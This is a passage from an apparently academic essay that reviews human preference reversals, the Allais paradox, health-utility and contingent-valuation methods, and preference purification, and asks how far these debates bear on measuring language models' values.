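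In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. When they sold a bet, a random draw set the buyer's offer, and the sale went through only if the offer was at least their stated price, so exaggerating the price could only lose them a good offer. Even so, 11 of the 14 reversed at least once in the predicted direction.

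The experimenter then tried to persuade those 11 to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only when he explained how he could keep taking their money. Someone who prices the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet, should be willing to buy the long shot for $8, swap it for the safe bet and sell that back for $4. They are then $4 poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. The last two students understood this and still refused to change their answers.

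### Trying to explain the reversals away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from how psychologists ran their experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979), they listed possible explanations and designed experiments to rule them out. The students might not have tried hard because little was at stake. Their winnings might have changed how much they cared about the next dollar. The word "sell" might have prompted them to ask for a high price, as people do when they haggle.

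Grether and Plott still found preference reversals, and even reported that the reversals became more common when people played for money, although later researchers have questioned how they measured this. Grether and Plott acknowledged that, taken at face value, the data are inconsistent with the economic theory of preference.

Experience with gambling didn't remove the effect either. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found it among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who were playing with real money.

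When Ford and colleagues asked language models for a price in two different ways, the answers favoured opposite offers in only about 7% of cases. We can't conclude from this that language models are more consistent than people, because Lichtenstein and Slovic picked pairs of bets that were equally good on average and likely to cause reversals, and most pairs would cause fewer.

### Thirty-nine measures of risk-taking

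Reversals show that two methods can disagree about a particular pair of bets. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) examines the broader question of whether different methods agree about who likes risk and who avoids it. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults each spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questions about attitudes or risky habits, and the rest were behavioural tasks, most of which paid real money. In one task, participants earned money for each pump of a virtual balloon but lost it if the balloon burst. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated the measures.

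| Type of measure | Number | Average correlation with others of the same type | Average correlation with itself after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported attitudes | 22 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Self-reported risky activities | 8 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Behavioural tasks | 9 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The self-reported attitudes and the behavioural tasks had an average correlation of just 0.06. Noise explains only part of this low correlation. Under the attenuation formula, measures with reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46 could still correlate at up to about 0.56. The gap between the two types of measure also remained after Frey and colleagues corrected the correlations for noise.

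They did find a general tendency to take risks, which accounted for about 19% of the variation across all the measures. Scores on it were very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months. But it came from the self-reports and explained little or nothing about the behavioural tasks. This counts against economists' usual view that choices with money at stake reveal people's preferences more reliably than what people say.

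Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, examined six of the behavioural tasks more closely. The share of people classed as risk-averse ranged from 21% in a card game to 100% in the balloon task. The tasks also ranked people differently, with correlations between the rankings of only 0.06 to 0.34. Estimates of how much people dislike losses conflicted too. In two sets of lotteries, the typical participant weighed losses 1.36 and 1.64 times as heavily as equal gains. In the card game, the figure was 0.43, so the same people seemed to care less about losses than about gains.

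*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest review to date, pooled data on 358 risk measures from 579,114 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. Self-reported attitudes had an average reliability of 0.61. Behavioural tasks averaged only 0.25, which is lower than the reliability of measures of people's passing moods.

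With reliabilities that low, two tasks shouldn't correlate above 0.25 even if they measure exactly the same thing. Their average correlation was 0.20, so noise might explain most of the disagreement among tasks. It doesn't explain the gap between tasks and attitudes well, since those could correlate up to about 0.39 but actually correlated at around 0.1 or less. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main problem. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Whether two measures were of the same type and covered the same area of life mattered much more.

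### Comparing these figures with language models

These correlations aren't directly comparable with the much higher ones for language models, because they measure how similarly two methods rank many people. The average correlation of 0.96 between rankings from different deployment contexts, for example, measures how similarly one model ranks many outcomes. A person's rankings of such varied outcomes would probably be highly correlated too.

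The closest equivalent for language models is Hung's estimate that a model's distinctive ranking, averaged over five formats, has a reliability of 0.35. The Spearman–Brown formula allows a rough comparison with human measures. The combined score from five behavioural tasks with an average correlation of 0.08, as in the study by Frey and colleagues, has a reliability of about 0.30. For five self-reported attitudes with an average correlation of 0.20, the reliability is about 0.56.

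Language models do about as badly on this test as people do when measured by behavioural tasks, and worse than people do when measured by questionnaires. The comparison is loose because Hung's estimate comes from only five models and concerns rankings of 15 outcomes, while the human studies measure a single trait.

### Three utilities for one illness

Health economists fit utilities to illnesses so that they can compare treatments. They give full health a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and they have three common ways to find the value of living with, say, chronic back pain:

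- **Standard gamble:** You can live with the pain or take a treatment that will either cure you or kill you. The utility of the pain is the lowest chance of a cure at which you would accept.
- **Time trade-off:** You can live ten years with the pain or a shorter time in full health. If you would accept eight healthy years, the utility is 0.8.
- **Rating scale:** You mark the pain on a line from the worst state to the best.

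The standard gamble is von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure, with full health as the best outcome and death as the worst. If people had one utility function for health, maximized expected utility, and counted each year equally, the standard gamble and the time trade-off would give the same number. In practice, the standard gamble usually gives the highest utilities and the rating scale the lowest.

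The results of each method also depend on something besides the illness. Many people are so reluctant to risk immediate death that they would accept only a very safe treatment, which raises the utility from the standard gamble. People who care less about distant years readily give up the last few, which lowers the utility from the time trade-off. People using the rating scale give up nothing, and their ratings depend partly on which other illnesses are listed.

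The difference can determine whether a patient gets treatment. Suppose the three methods put the utility of living with back pain at 0.92, 0.80 and 0.65, and a drug removes the pain for £5,000 a year. Each year of use would add 0.08, 0.20 or 0.35 of a healthy year, so one healthy year would cost £62,500, £25,000 or about £14,300. A health service that pays up to £30,000 for a healthy year would reject the drug under the first method and approve it under the other two.

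Health agencies need a number, so they generally choose a standard method and apply it to every treatment. This makes comparisons between treatments fairer, but it doesn't show which method measures people's preferences correctly. The same is true of using one forced-choice prompt to compare language models.

### Paying to save birds

Environmental economists face a harder problem, because things like the survival of wild birds have no market price. They often use contingent valuation, a type of survey that asks people how much they would pay for one of these, such as a programme to prevent oil spills.

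In the early 1990s, the US government had to decide whether polluters should pay damages based on such surveys. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) appointed a panel chaired by the Nobel laureate economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel published its findings in the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993).

The panel reviewed a survey about migratory birds dying in oil-filled ponds. On average, people were willing to pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. In another survey, people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than the lakes in one region. The panel accepted that extra birds might be worth less than the first few, but found it hard to see how a rational person could value the first 2,000 and place no value on the next 198,000.

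The survey described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so people may have taken these to be roughly the same. The panel noted this possible defence but still thought the result raised serious questions.

When answers hardly respond to quantity, the value of a single unit becomes almost arbitrary. If people would pay $50 whether a survey asks about 2,000 birds or 200,000, each bird is worth 100 times as much in the first survey as in the second. Exchange rates between lives derived from a language model's utilities have the same weakness when those utilities rise only slowly with the number of lives.

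The panel also looked at studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid. Norwegians said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they did when given the chance. In a study of two rivers in Montana, more people offered to donate when the donation was hypothetical, but among those willing to give, hypothetical and real donations were of similar size. A survey about strawberries overestimated how many people would buy, sometimes by 50%, but the panel thought it would be going too far to say that the survey contained no information about demand.

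The panel gave two reasons for economists to insist on consistency rather than simply accept people's answers. First, it didn't know how to reason about values without assuming some rationality. Second, nobody can check these answers against a market price, so they should at least be consistent before anyone trusts that they correspond to anything real. The second reason applies equally to a language model's answers about human lives.

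Arrow and colleagues nevertheless concluded that contingent valuation can be reliable enough to give a court or agency a starting point for setting damages. They attached many conditions, and for some of these they put the burden of proof on whoever ran the survey. In particular, they wanted evidence that people's answers respond to the scale of the damage. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) describes the debate as "highly charged".

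Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman rejected the panel's conclusion in a 1994 article, *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* They argued that the surveys don't measure economic preferences. People may instead be expressing approval of a good cause or enjoying the feeling of being generous, which would explain why the number of birds made no difference. They thought better instructions wouldn't solve the problem, because the survey would still measure the wrong construct. They therefore preferred having no estimate to using a misleading one.

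Michael Hanemann replied in the same journal issue that the worst results came from badly designed surveys, and that answers to better surveys do vary with quantity. Both sides agreed that insensitivity to quantity would be a serious flaw, but disagreed about whether it was limited to some surveys or inherent in the method.

### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

One explanation for all these results is that people often don't have a preference until someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), and he and Sarah Lichtenstein edited a 2006 collection with the same title. On this view, people asked to price an unfamiliar bet work out a value from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling a stored one, so a different question can produce a different answer. A student in the 1971 experiment described something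 like this when he said his view of the long shot changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

On this view, there may be no true utility for the methods to recover. Pedroni and colleagues lean towards this explanation because people seemed to use different strategies in different tasks. A mathematical model that described a person's decisions well in one task often described them poorly in another.

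Answers that people construct on the spot needn't be random. Most people haven't memorized the product of 17 and 24, but they can work it out by several methods and get 408 each time. With bets, however, different methods lead to different answers. Frey and colleagues suggest that self-reports of risk-taking agree better with one another because people answer them by recalling similar episodes from their lives.

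Plott, who had failed to explain the reversals away, later proposed an alternative called the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people do have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. In his view, their first answers in a laboratory may be impulsive or confused, so we should judge the theory by what they do once they understand the task.

Some evidence supports him. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals persisted despite the changes Grether and Plott made, but that Cox and Grether later reduced them. In auction experiments where people set selling prices over several rounds, the opening prices produced the usual reversals, but by the end the reversals involved significantly less money. Some experiments with repetition and feedback also found that the remaining reversals went about equally in both directions, as we would expect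 from random error.

However, an auction also shows people what others think a bet is worth. Someone who lowers their price after seeing everyone else's may be copying them rather than discovering a preference. Researchers could test this by having the other bidders set high prices in one group's auctions and low prices in another's. If people are discovering their own preferences, both groups should end up with similar prices.

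If practice is what makes preferences consistent, as Plott hypothesizes, we should still expect human answers to remain unstable on the questions that matter most here, such as how much people value preventing an oil spill or how they would trade lives in one country against lives in another. People can't learn these preferences from hundreds of repeated choices, as they can when they buy a brand of coffee.

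### What carries over to language models

Different methods of measuring preferences about risk, health and wildlife give conflicting results for most people, but this doesn't prove that people have no such preferences. So a conflict between a language model's choices and the prices it gives doesn't by itself set it apart from us. However, an exchange rate that depends on the question is still unreliable for anyone who wants to use it, even though human exchange rates have the same problem.

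Apparent differences between people and models sometimes disappear when both are asked the same kind of question. In pairwise choices, language models almost always rank saving more lives above saving fewer, whereas people would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. But a pairwise choice shows the model both numbers, while the bird survey showed each person only one. Marks and Vollberg similarly found that two language models' ratings of sums of money barely changed with the amount until the models were shown all the amounts together.

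Repeating a question is a much weaker test for models than for people. A person who gives the same answer six months later does so despite changes in mood and circumstance, and probably without remembering the first answer. A model given the same prompt twice repeats the same computation, apart from the random sampling of its answer. Changing the deployment context is closer to a six-month gap for a person, and it can change how a model ranks lives.

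Self-reports, the measures that work best for people, may also be less suitable for language models. Frey and colleagues cite a review of research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by those who knew them. The figure for behavioural tasks was about 0.1. If self-reports work because people remember how they have acted, a language model in a fresh conversation is at a disadvantage, since it has no memory of its earlier conversations. Any accuracy in its self-reports would have to come from elsewhere, such as what it learned about its own behaviour in training.

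## Why did economists keep the axioms after people were found to violate them?

In the mid-twentieth century, economists often used expected utility both as a normative theory of how people ought to choose and as a descriptive theory of how they do choose. Experiments have since shown that people violate its axioms in predictable ways, and economists now have better descriptive theories. Many economists still recommend expected utility to anyone who wants to choose well. They have defended it on several grounds, only some of which support that recommendation.

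### The Allais choices

The best-known violation dates from a conference in Paris in May 1952. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to make two choices between gambles. Converted to round sums in dollars, the first was between these options:

- **Option 1:** $1 million for certain.
- **Option 2:** a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

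The second choice was between two long shots:

- **Option 3:** an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- **Option 4:** a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Savage chose options 1 and 4. *The Noble Savage* (2010), a post on the blog The Big Questions, reports that over half of the people Allais later surveyed did the same, as did about a third of the blogger's own students. A certain million seems too good to risk, but chances of 10% and 11% feel almost the same, so people choose the bigger prize.

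No utility function allows this pair of choices. If someone who maximises expected utility takes option 1, then

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

If the same person takes option 4, then

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m)

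This is the reverse of the earlier inequality. The derivation doesn't depend on how much the person likes money or dislikes risk. A very cautious person can choose options 1 and 3, and a bold one can choose 2 and 4, but nobody who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer both 1 and 4.

To see which axiom is at fault, imagine that a numbered ticket, drawn from 100, decides each gamble:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
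|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Option 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option you take. On the other eleven tickets, both choices are between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Under the independence axiom, those 89 tickets should make no difference, so anyone who takes option 1 should also take option 3.

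As Mongin (2019) explains in *The Allais paradox*, this argument also assumes that the chooser treats a lottery whose prize is another lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Someone could therefore accept independence, reject this assumption, and still choose options 1 and 4.

Mongin shows that Allais was writing about "the rational man", although economists now mostly cite the Allais choices as evidence about how people behave. Allais thought a very prudent person could reasonably choose options 1 and 4. In his view, the 89% chance of $1 million matters because it is part of what makes option 1 safe. The dispute in Paris was mainly about how people should choose, so pointing out that Savage's theory was normative could not have settled it.

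### Preferences that run in a circle

The Allais choices violate independence but not transitivity. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published evidence that people can also violate transitivity. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. At each step, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance rose by 1/24. He showed the chances as shaded slices of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart except by their prizes.

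People who followed the pattern Tversky had predicted took the bigger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when choosing between the first and fifth, where the difference in the slices was obvious. They therefore preferred the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on to the fifth, but preferred the fifth to the first. Tversky had chosen the eight students in the main experiment because a pretest suggested they might behave like this, so his results show that such cycles can occur, not how common they are.

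A less damaging explanation is that the students' preferences may have changed from one occasion to the next. Tversky asked about each pair many times and looked at which gamble a student usually chose. Suppose a student ranks three gambles x, y, z on a third of occasions, y, z, x on another third, and z, x, y on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but the student chooses x over y two-thirds of the time, and does the same for y over z and z over x. The student's usual choices therefore form a cycle, even though the student never has circular preferences on any one occasion.

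### Savage corrects himself

After the lunch in Paris, Savage kept his theory and decided that he had made a mistake. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes laying out the gambles by ticket number, much as in the table above. He saw that his choice mattered only if one of the first eleven tickets came up, and asked himself what he would want in that case. He wanted the certain sum, so he kept his first choice and reversed the second. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers.

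Savage compared his error to one a man might make when buying a car. The man is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because that seems small next to the price of the car. But as The Big Questions quotes Savage, the man realises his mistake when he reflects that he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car. Like the outcome of tickets 12–100, the price of the car is the same whichever option he chooses, but it changes how he sees the difference between the options.

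Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, note that Savage looked at the gambles in a new way and formed a new preference between options 3 and 4. He didn't argue from the premise that rationality requires obeying the axiom. That premise would not have told him which of his two choices to change. They think this shows how someone can reason their way to satisfying an axiom. It doesn't show that everyone who looks at the gambles this way will form the same preference, or that those who don't are mistaken.

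One way to resist Savage is to say that the two "nothings" are different. If you take option 2 and draw ticket 1, you have thrown away a certain million and may never forgive yourself. If you take option 4 and win nothing, you would probably have won nothing anyway. Call the utility of winning nothing after giving up a certain million u(regret). The two inequalities then become

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u(regret)

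0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m)

Both can be true if u(regret) is low enough, so a person who dreads regret can choose options 1 and 4 and still maximise expected utility. But if we may split outcomes whenever someone seems to violate an axiom, we can make any choices fit, and the axioms no longer rule anything out. A defender of the axioms therefore has to say which differences between outcomes are reasonable to care about, and the axioms don't settle that.

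Savage was less rigid about his axioms than his published replies suggest. Zappia, who studied Savage's private exchanges with Daniel Ellsberg and other critics, reports that Savage was willing to consider a more realistic set of axioms if his critics could supply one.

### Paying to end up where you started

Another normative defence is that people who violate the axioms can lose money for nothing. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter used an argument of this kind, called a money pump, on the students who priced one bet higher but chose the other. The argument is simpler for someone with Tversky's cycle. Suppose she holds the fifth gamble and will pay five cents to exchange any gamble for one she prefers. She pays to move to the fourth gamble, then the third, the second and the first. But she prefers the fifth to the first, so she pays again to get the fifth back. She is now 25 cents poorer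 and holds the gamble she started with, and the trader can repeat the process.

The main objection is that if she knows which trades the trader will offer, she can turn down the first one, even though she prefers the fourth gamble to the fifth. The money pump works only if she judges each offer as though it were the last. Philosophers have since designed pumps that also work on people who look ahead, but these rely on further assumptions about how such people predict and respond to their own later choices.

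The Allais choices violate an axiom other than transitivity, so exploiting them requires a different money pump. Suppose someone chooses options 1 and 4, and would also rather have $1 million for certain than a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She starts with option 3, which pays $1 million if one of tickets 1–11 is drawn. For $1, a trader offers to replace that prize with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. This would turn option 3 into option 4, which she prefers, so she pays the $1.

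The trader then announces whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she wins nothing, as she would have with option 3, and is $1 poorer. If it is, the trader offers to change the prize back to a certain $1 million for another dollar, and she accepts. Either way, she ends up $1 or $2 worse off than if she had refused to trade.

She could escape the pump by keeping to her original plan and refusing the second trade. Supporters of independence reply that a rational person should choose what she most wants at the time, whatever she planned earlier. Their opponents see nothing irrational in sticking to a plan or letting past risks affect a choice. The pump therefore supports independence only for those who already think that past plans should not constrain present choices.

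### Defending the model without advising the chooser

Milton Friedman gave a different defense of economic models in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions. He gave the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by supposing that he solves the equations of motion, even though he doesn't. Similarly, expected utility could predict how people buy insurance or shares even if no one calculates an expected utility.

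This is a good reply to the objection that people don't do sums in their heads, but a weaker one to Allais, whose example is about what people choose. When people choose options 1 and 4, the theory's prediction fails, which counts against it by Friedman's own standard. An economist can still say that the theory predicts well enough in the markets that matter, but that claim has to be checked case by case.

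Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, thinks Allais and his critics were talking past each other because they understood axioms differently. Savage and Friedman treated axioms as general characterisations that can be useful even if they don't fit every case. Allais treated each axiom as an exact empirical claim that a single clear observation could refute.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a more recent defence in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They hold that economics is about people's choices, not what goes on in their minds. In their view, a utility function is only a compact description of what someone chooses. Because economic models aren't about brains or happiness, brain scans and reports of happiness can't refute them.

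Their argument doesn't protect expected utility from evidence about choices, and isn't meant to. When choices conflict with a model, economists can replace it with another model of choice. Gul had done so in 1991, with a theory of disappointment that allows the Allais choices.

Suppose a woman has chosen options 1 and 4 and asks whether she should change her mind. Savage would show her the table of tickets and expect her to revise one of her answers. A believer in money pumps would warn her that she could lose money. Friedman's argument doesn't help her decide, because it concerns how well a theory predicts what people like her do. Gul and Pesendorfer's doesn't help either, because they would have an economist record her choices and look for a model that fits them. Economists have often used these last two arguments to justify keeping the axioms, but the same arguments could equally justify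 keeping a theory that nobody thinks people ought to follow.

### Do people accept the axioms when they think about them?

Savage's reply rests on what one expert decided after reflection. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed applying the same test to everyone. By his definition, as Dietrich and colleagues quote it, behaviour is rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. If people change their choices once they understand the axioms, he thinks economists may "preach" the classical theory to help them choose better.

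Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had run such a test in 1974, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices, showed each person an argument against their answers, and asked them to choose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that a later experiment confirmed the result.

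In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used a different method and reached a more favourable verdict. They first asked 110 people, mainly students, whether they wanted each of six rules, including transitivity and independence, to govern their choices. They illustrated the rules with coloured circles that could stand for any lottery with prizes of up to $30. Anyone who accepted a rule agreed to let it determine a choice for them, possibly with real money at stake.

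The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because they tend to lead people to violate the axioms. Whenever a choice broke a rule that the participant had accepted, the screen showed the choice and the rule side by side. Participants could change the choice, give up the rule, do both or do neither.

| | Accepted the rule | Conflicts where they changed their choices to fit | Conflicts where they gave up only the rule | Conflicts they left alone |
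|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six rules | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining conflicts, participants changed both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

People who accepted a rule were no less likely to break it than people who rejected it. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, because participants were far more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule.

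The figures for independence are much less convincing than the overall ones. Participants changed their choices to fit it in only 34% of conflicts, and some of those changes may reflect a general willingness to follow rules. To check for this, the researchers included a deliberately absurd opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A. Few people accepted these opposites, but those who accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it in 24% of conflicts, not far below the rate for independence itself.

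In an online version with 500 people, both figures were 31%. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that online participants paid less attention. But carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people reject independence. Participants who scored above average on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to give up the axiom (30%) as to change their choices (27%). Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices (36%) as to give up the axiom (17%).

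Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time and found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms. One was transitivity. The other requires that if you would choose x from a menu of x, y and z, you also choose it when z is unavailable. They repeated the experiment for this second axiom with 451 new participants and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller. They did not find good evidence that people treat violations of independence as mistakes.

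People also answer different questions under the two methods. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes one method as introducing the axioms in abstract terms and asking people to endorse them before making any choices, and the other as confronting people directly. A principle can seem obviously right in general and lose its appeal when following it means giving up an option you like. Philosophers face the same problem when an attractive moral principle has a repugnant consequence, and they sometimes give up the principle.

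People may also leave a conflict unresolved because they haven't understood it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that this is more likely for rules such as independence, which involve mixtures of lotteries. Gilboa's definition seems too generous, since it counts someone as choosing rationally even if she keeps her choices because she couldn't follow the explanation.

Such experiments may be unable to settle what is rational. A correct rule of probability would still be correct even if most people rejected it after a teacher had explained it. But Allais wanted what he called an "experimental definition of rationality", and Mongin defends a version of it. Mongin would have experimenters ask people for their reasons as well as their choices, identify those who reason well, and give weight to the rules those people endorse. On this approach, transitivity currently has much better support than independence.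 This matters for measurement because even putting outcomes in order requires transitivity, while independence gives meaning to the gaps between their utilities.

### One theory to predict and another to advise

Descriptive economics did change. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which drops the independence axiom and describes how people depart from expected utility. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than equal gains. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which tend to be too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones.

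Decision weights can explain the Allais choices. Suppose someone values winning nothing at 0, $1 million at 1, and $5 million at 1.5. They give a 10% chance a weight of 0.14, an 11% chance 0.15, and an 89% chance 0.75. Option 2 is then worth 0.14 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.96, which is less than the 1 for the certain million. Option 4 is worth 0.14 × 1.5 = 0.21, which is more than the 0.15 for option 3. If the same person used the true probabilities instead of the weights, they would value option 2 at 1.04 and take it.

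In a passage that Dietrich and colleagues quote, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and that people normally correct them once they notice. Psychologists often use similar language. Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, calls the usual pair of choices "nonnormative" because the shared 89% chance should have no effect. Researchers therefore used prospect theory to predict choices and expected utility to judge them.

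### Correcting the answers

This division causes a problem for anyone who needs to measure utilities. A doctor who uses expected utility to advise a patient needs to know the patient's utilities. The usual methods calculate these from the patient's answers by assuming that people already maximise expected utility. If they don't, the doctor bases the recommendation on distorted utilities.

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a way to keep using expected utility when people's answers violate it. The method uses prospect theory to infer the utilities behind someone's answers, then puts those utilities into an expected utility calculation. Ideally, an interviewer would discuss any inconsistencies with the person and let them revise their answers. The corrections are for cases where that isn't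 possible.

The patient with back pain from the previous section can show how this kind of correction works. Her utility of 0.92 from the standard gamble meant that she would risk death only for at least a 92% chance of a cure. Under prospect theory, she takes her present condition as the reference point, so a cure is a gain and death is a loss.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated typical values for the weights in 1992. On those estimates, a 92% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.74, an 8% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.15, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Let U be the utility of living with the pain, with death at 0 and full health at 1. A cure then adds 1 − U and death takes away U. She is indifferent when

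0.74 × (1 − U) = 2.25 × 0.15 × U

which gives a U of about 0.69. With this figure, the drug that the health service rejected at £62,500 per healthy year would cost about £16,000, well within the £30,000 limit.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested their corrections on the standard gamble and on a method in which people state what certain outcome would be exactly as good as a given gamble. Expected utility implies that both methods should produce the same utilities, but they did so only after the researchers applied the corrections.

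That is evidence of convergent validity, and better evidence than a single method could provide. But two corrected methods could agree on a number that the patient would reject. The correction also uses averages. If a patient who weights probabilities accurately and isn't especially averse to losses answers 92%, her utility is 0.92, and the correction would wrongly lower it.

### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

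Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the assumption behind such corrections. They use the term "preference purification" for the general approach in which economists treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes, then try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences when the person chooses.

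If preferences work like that, removing the distortion recovers real preferences. If people construct their preferences when someone asks, as Slovic believed, there may be no consistent set underneath for the corrected utility to describe. Dietrich and colleagues complain that supporters of purification have generally not explained the psychology of the error-free reasoning it assumes.

The correction treats the patient's extra aversion to losses as a bias and removes it. But she fears death, and may think it entirely reasonable to give special weight to losing the life she has. We can use prospect theory to describe how that aversion affects her answers, but not to decide whether it is a mistake.

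Inconsistency doesn't show which choice was mistaken either. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Changing any one of these choices would make the preferences transitive. To know which one to correct, an economist would need evidence that something went wrong when the person made it, such as a misread number. Similarly, Savage could have restored consistency by switching to option 2 and keeping option 4.

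*The econ within or the econ above* argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, purified preferences can be part of a standard for assessing someone's actual preferences, and needn't be the output of a hidden reasoner. This avoids the implausible psychology, but an economist who wants to calculate a patient's utility still has to decide which of her conflicting answers to revise.

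B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered a way to avoid that decision in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They call one option unambiguously better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however an experimenter words or arranges the question. This doesn't require finding true preferences behind her choices. Economists may leave out some choices, but only if they have evidence beyond the violation of an axiom that these are a poor guide, for example because she misunderstood what was on offer.

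This method never produces a circular ranking. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x when she sees two options at a time. If she sees all three together, she has to choose one of them, say x. She has then chosen x when z was available, so z is no longer unambiguously better than x, which breaks the circle. The method also doesn't assume independence, so if she always makes the Allais choices, taking option 1 over option 2 and option 4 over option 3, it keeps both rankings.

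But the method often gives no answer. If someone would pay up to $30 for an item under one wording and up to $50 under another, she is better off buying it at $20 and worse off buying it at $60. At $40, she would buy it under one wording but not the other, so the method can't determine whether buying it makes her better off. A health service has to accept or reject a drug even when the method gives no answer, which helps to explain why people whose job is to make such decisions still calculate a single utility.

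## Does the economists' defence apply to language models?

An economist can accept that people violate expected utility and still use it to work out what they prefer. The reasoning behind corrections such as the one for the patient with back pain runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent would endorse the axioms.
2. Choices that violate the axioms are errors around a settled preference.
3. A good procedure removes the errors.
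4. The corrected utilities are therefore the agent's preferences.

If this argument worked for language models, researchers could treat the effects of wording and context as errors, correct for them, and report what remains as the model's values. Economists and philosophers already dispute whether its premises hold for people, and applying it to language models raises further difficulties.

### Can a model endorse an axiom?

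If you ask a chatbot whether preferences should be transitive, it will probably say yes and describe a money pump. Its training text includes economics textbooks, so this shows that it has learned the standard view, but not that it accepts it. Its choices could also reflect what it has learned rather than what it prefers. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) put 16 questions to models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and classified their answers as rational or human-like. A model could have learned either kind of answer from its training text, because discussions of the Allais choices usually give both.

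A model might also satisfy the axioms because it predicts that people do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models greatly overestimate how rational people are when asked to predict how they will do on a test of rationality. A model that answered by estimating what people prefer could therefore obey the axioms more strictly than people do.

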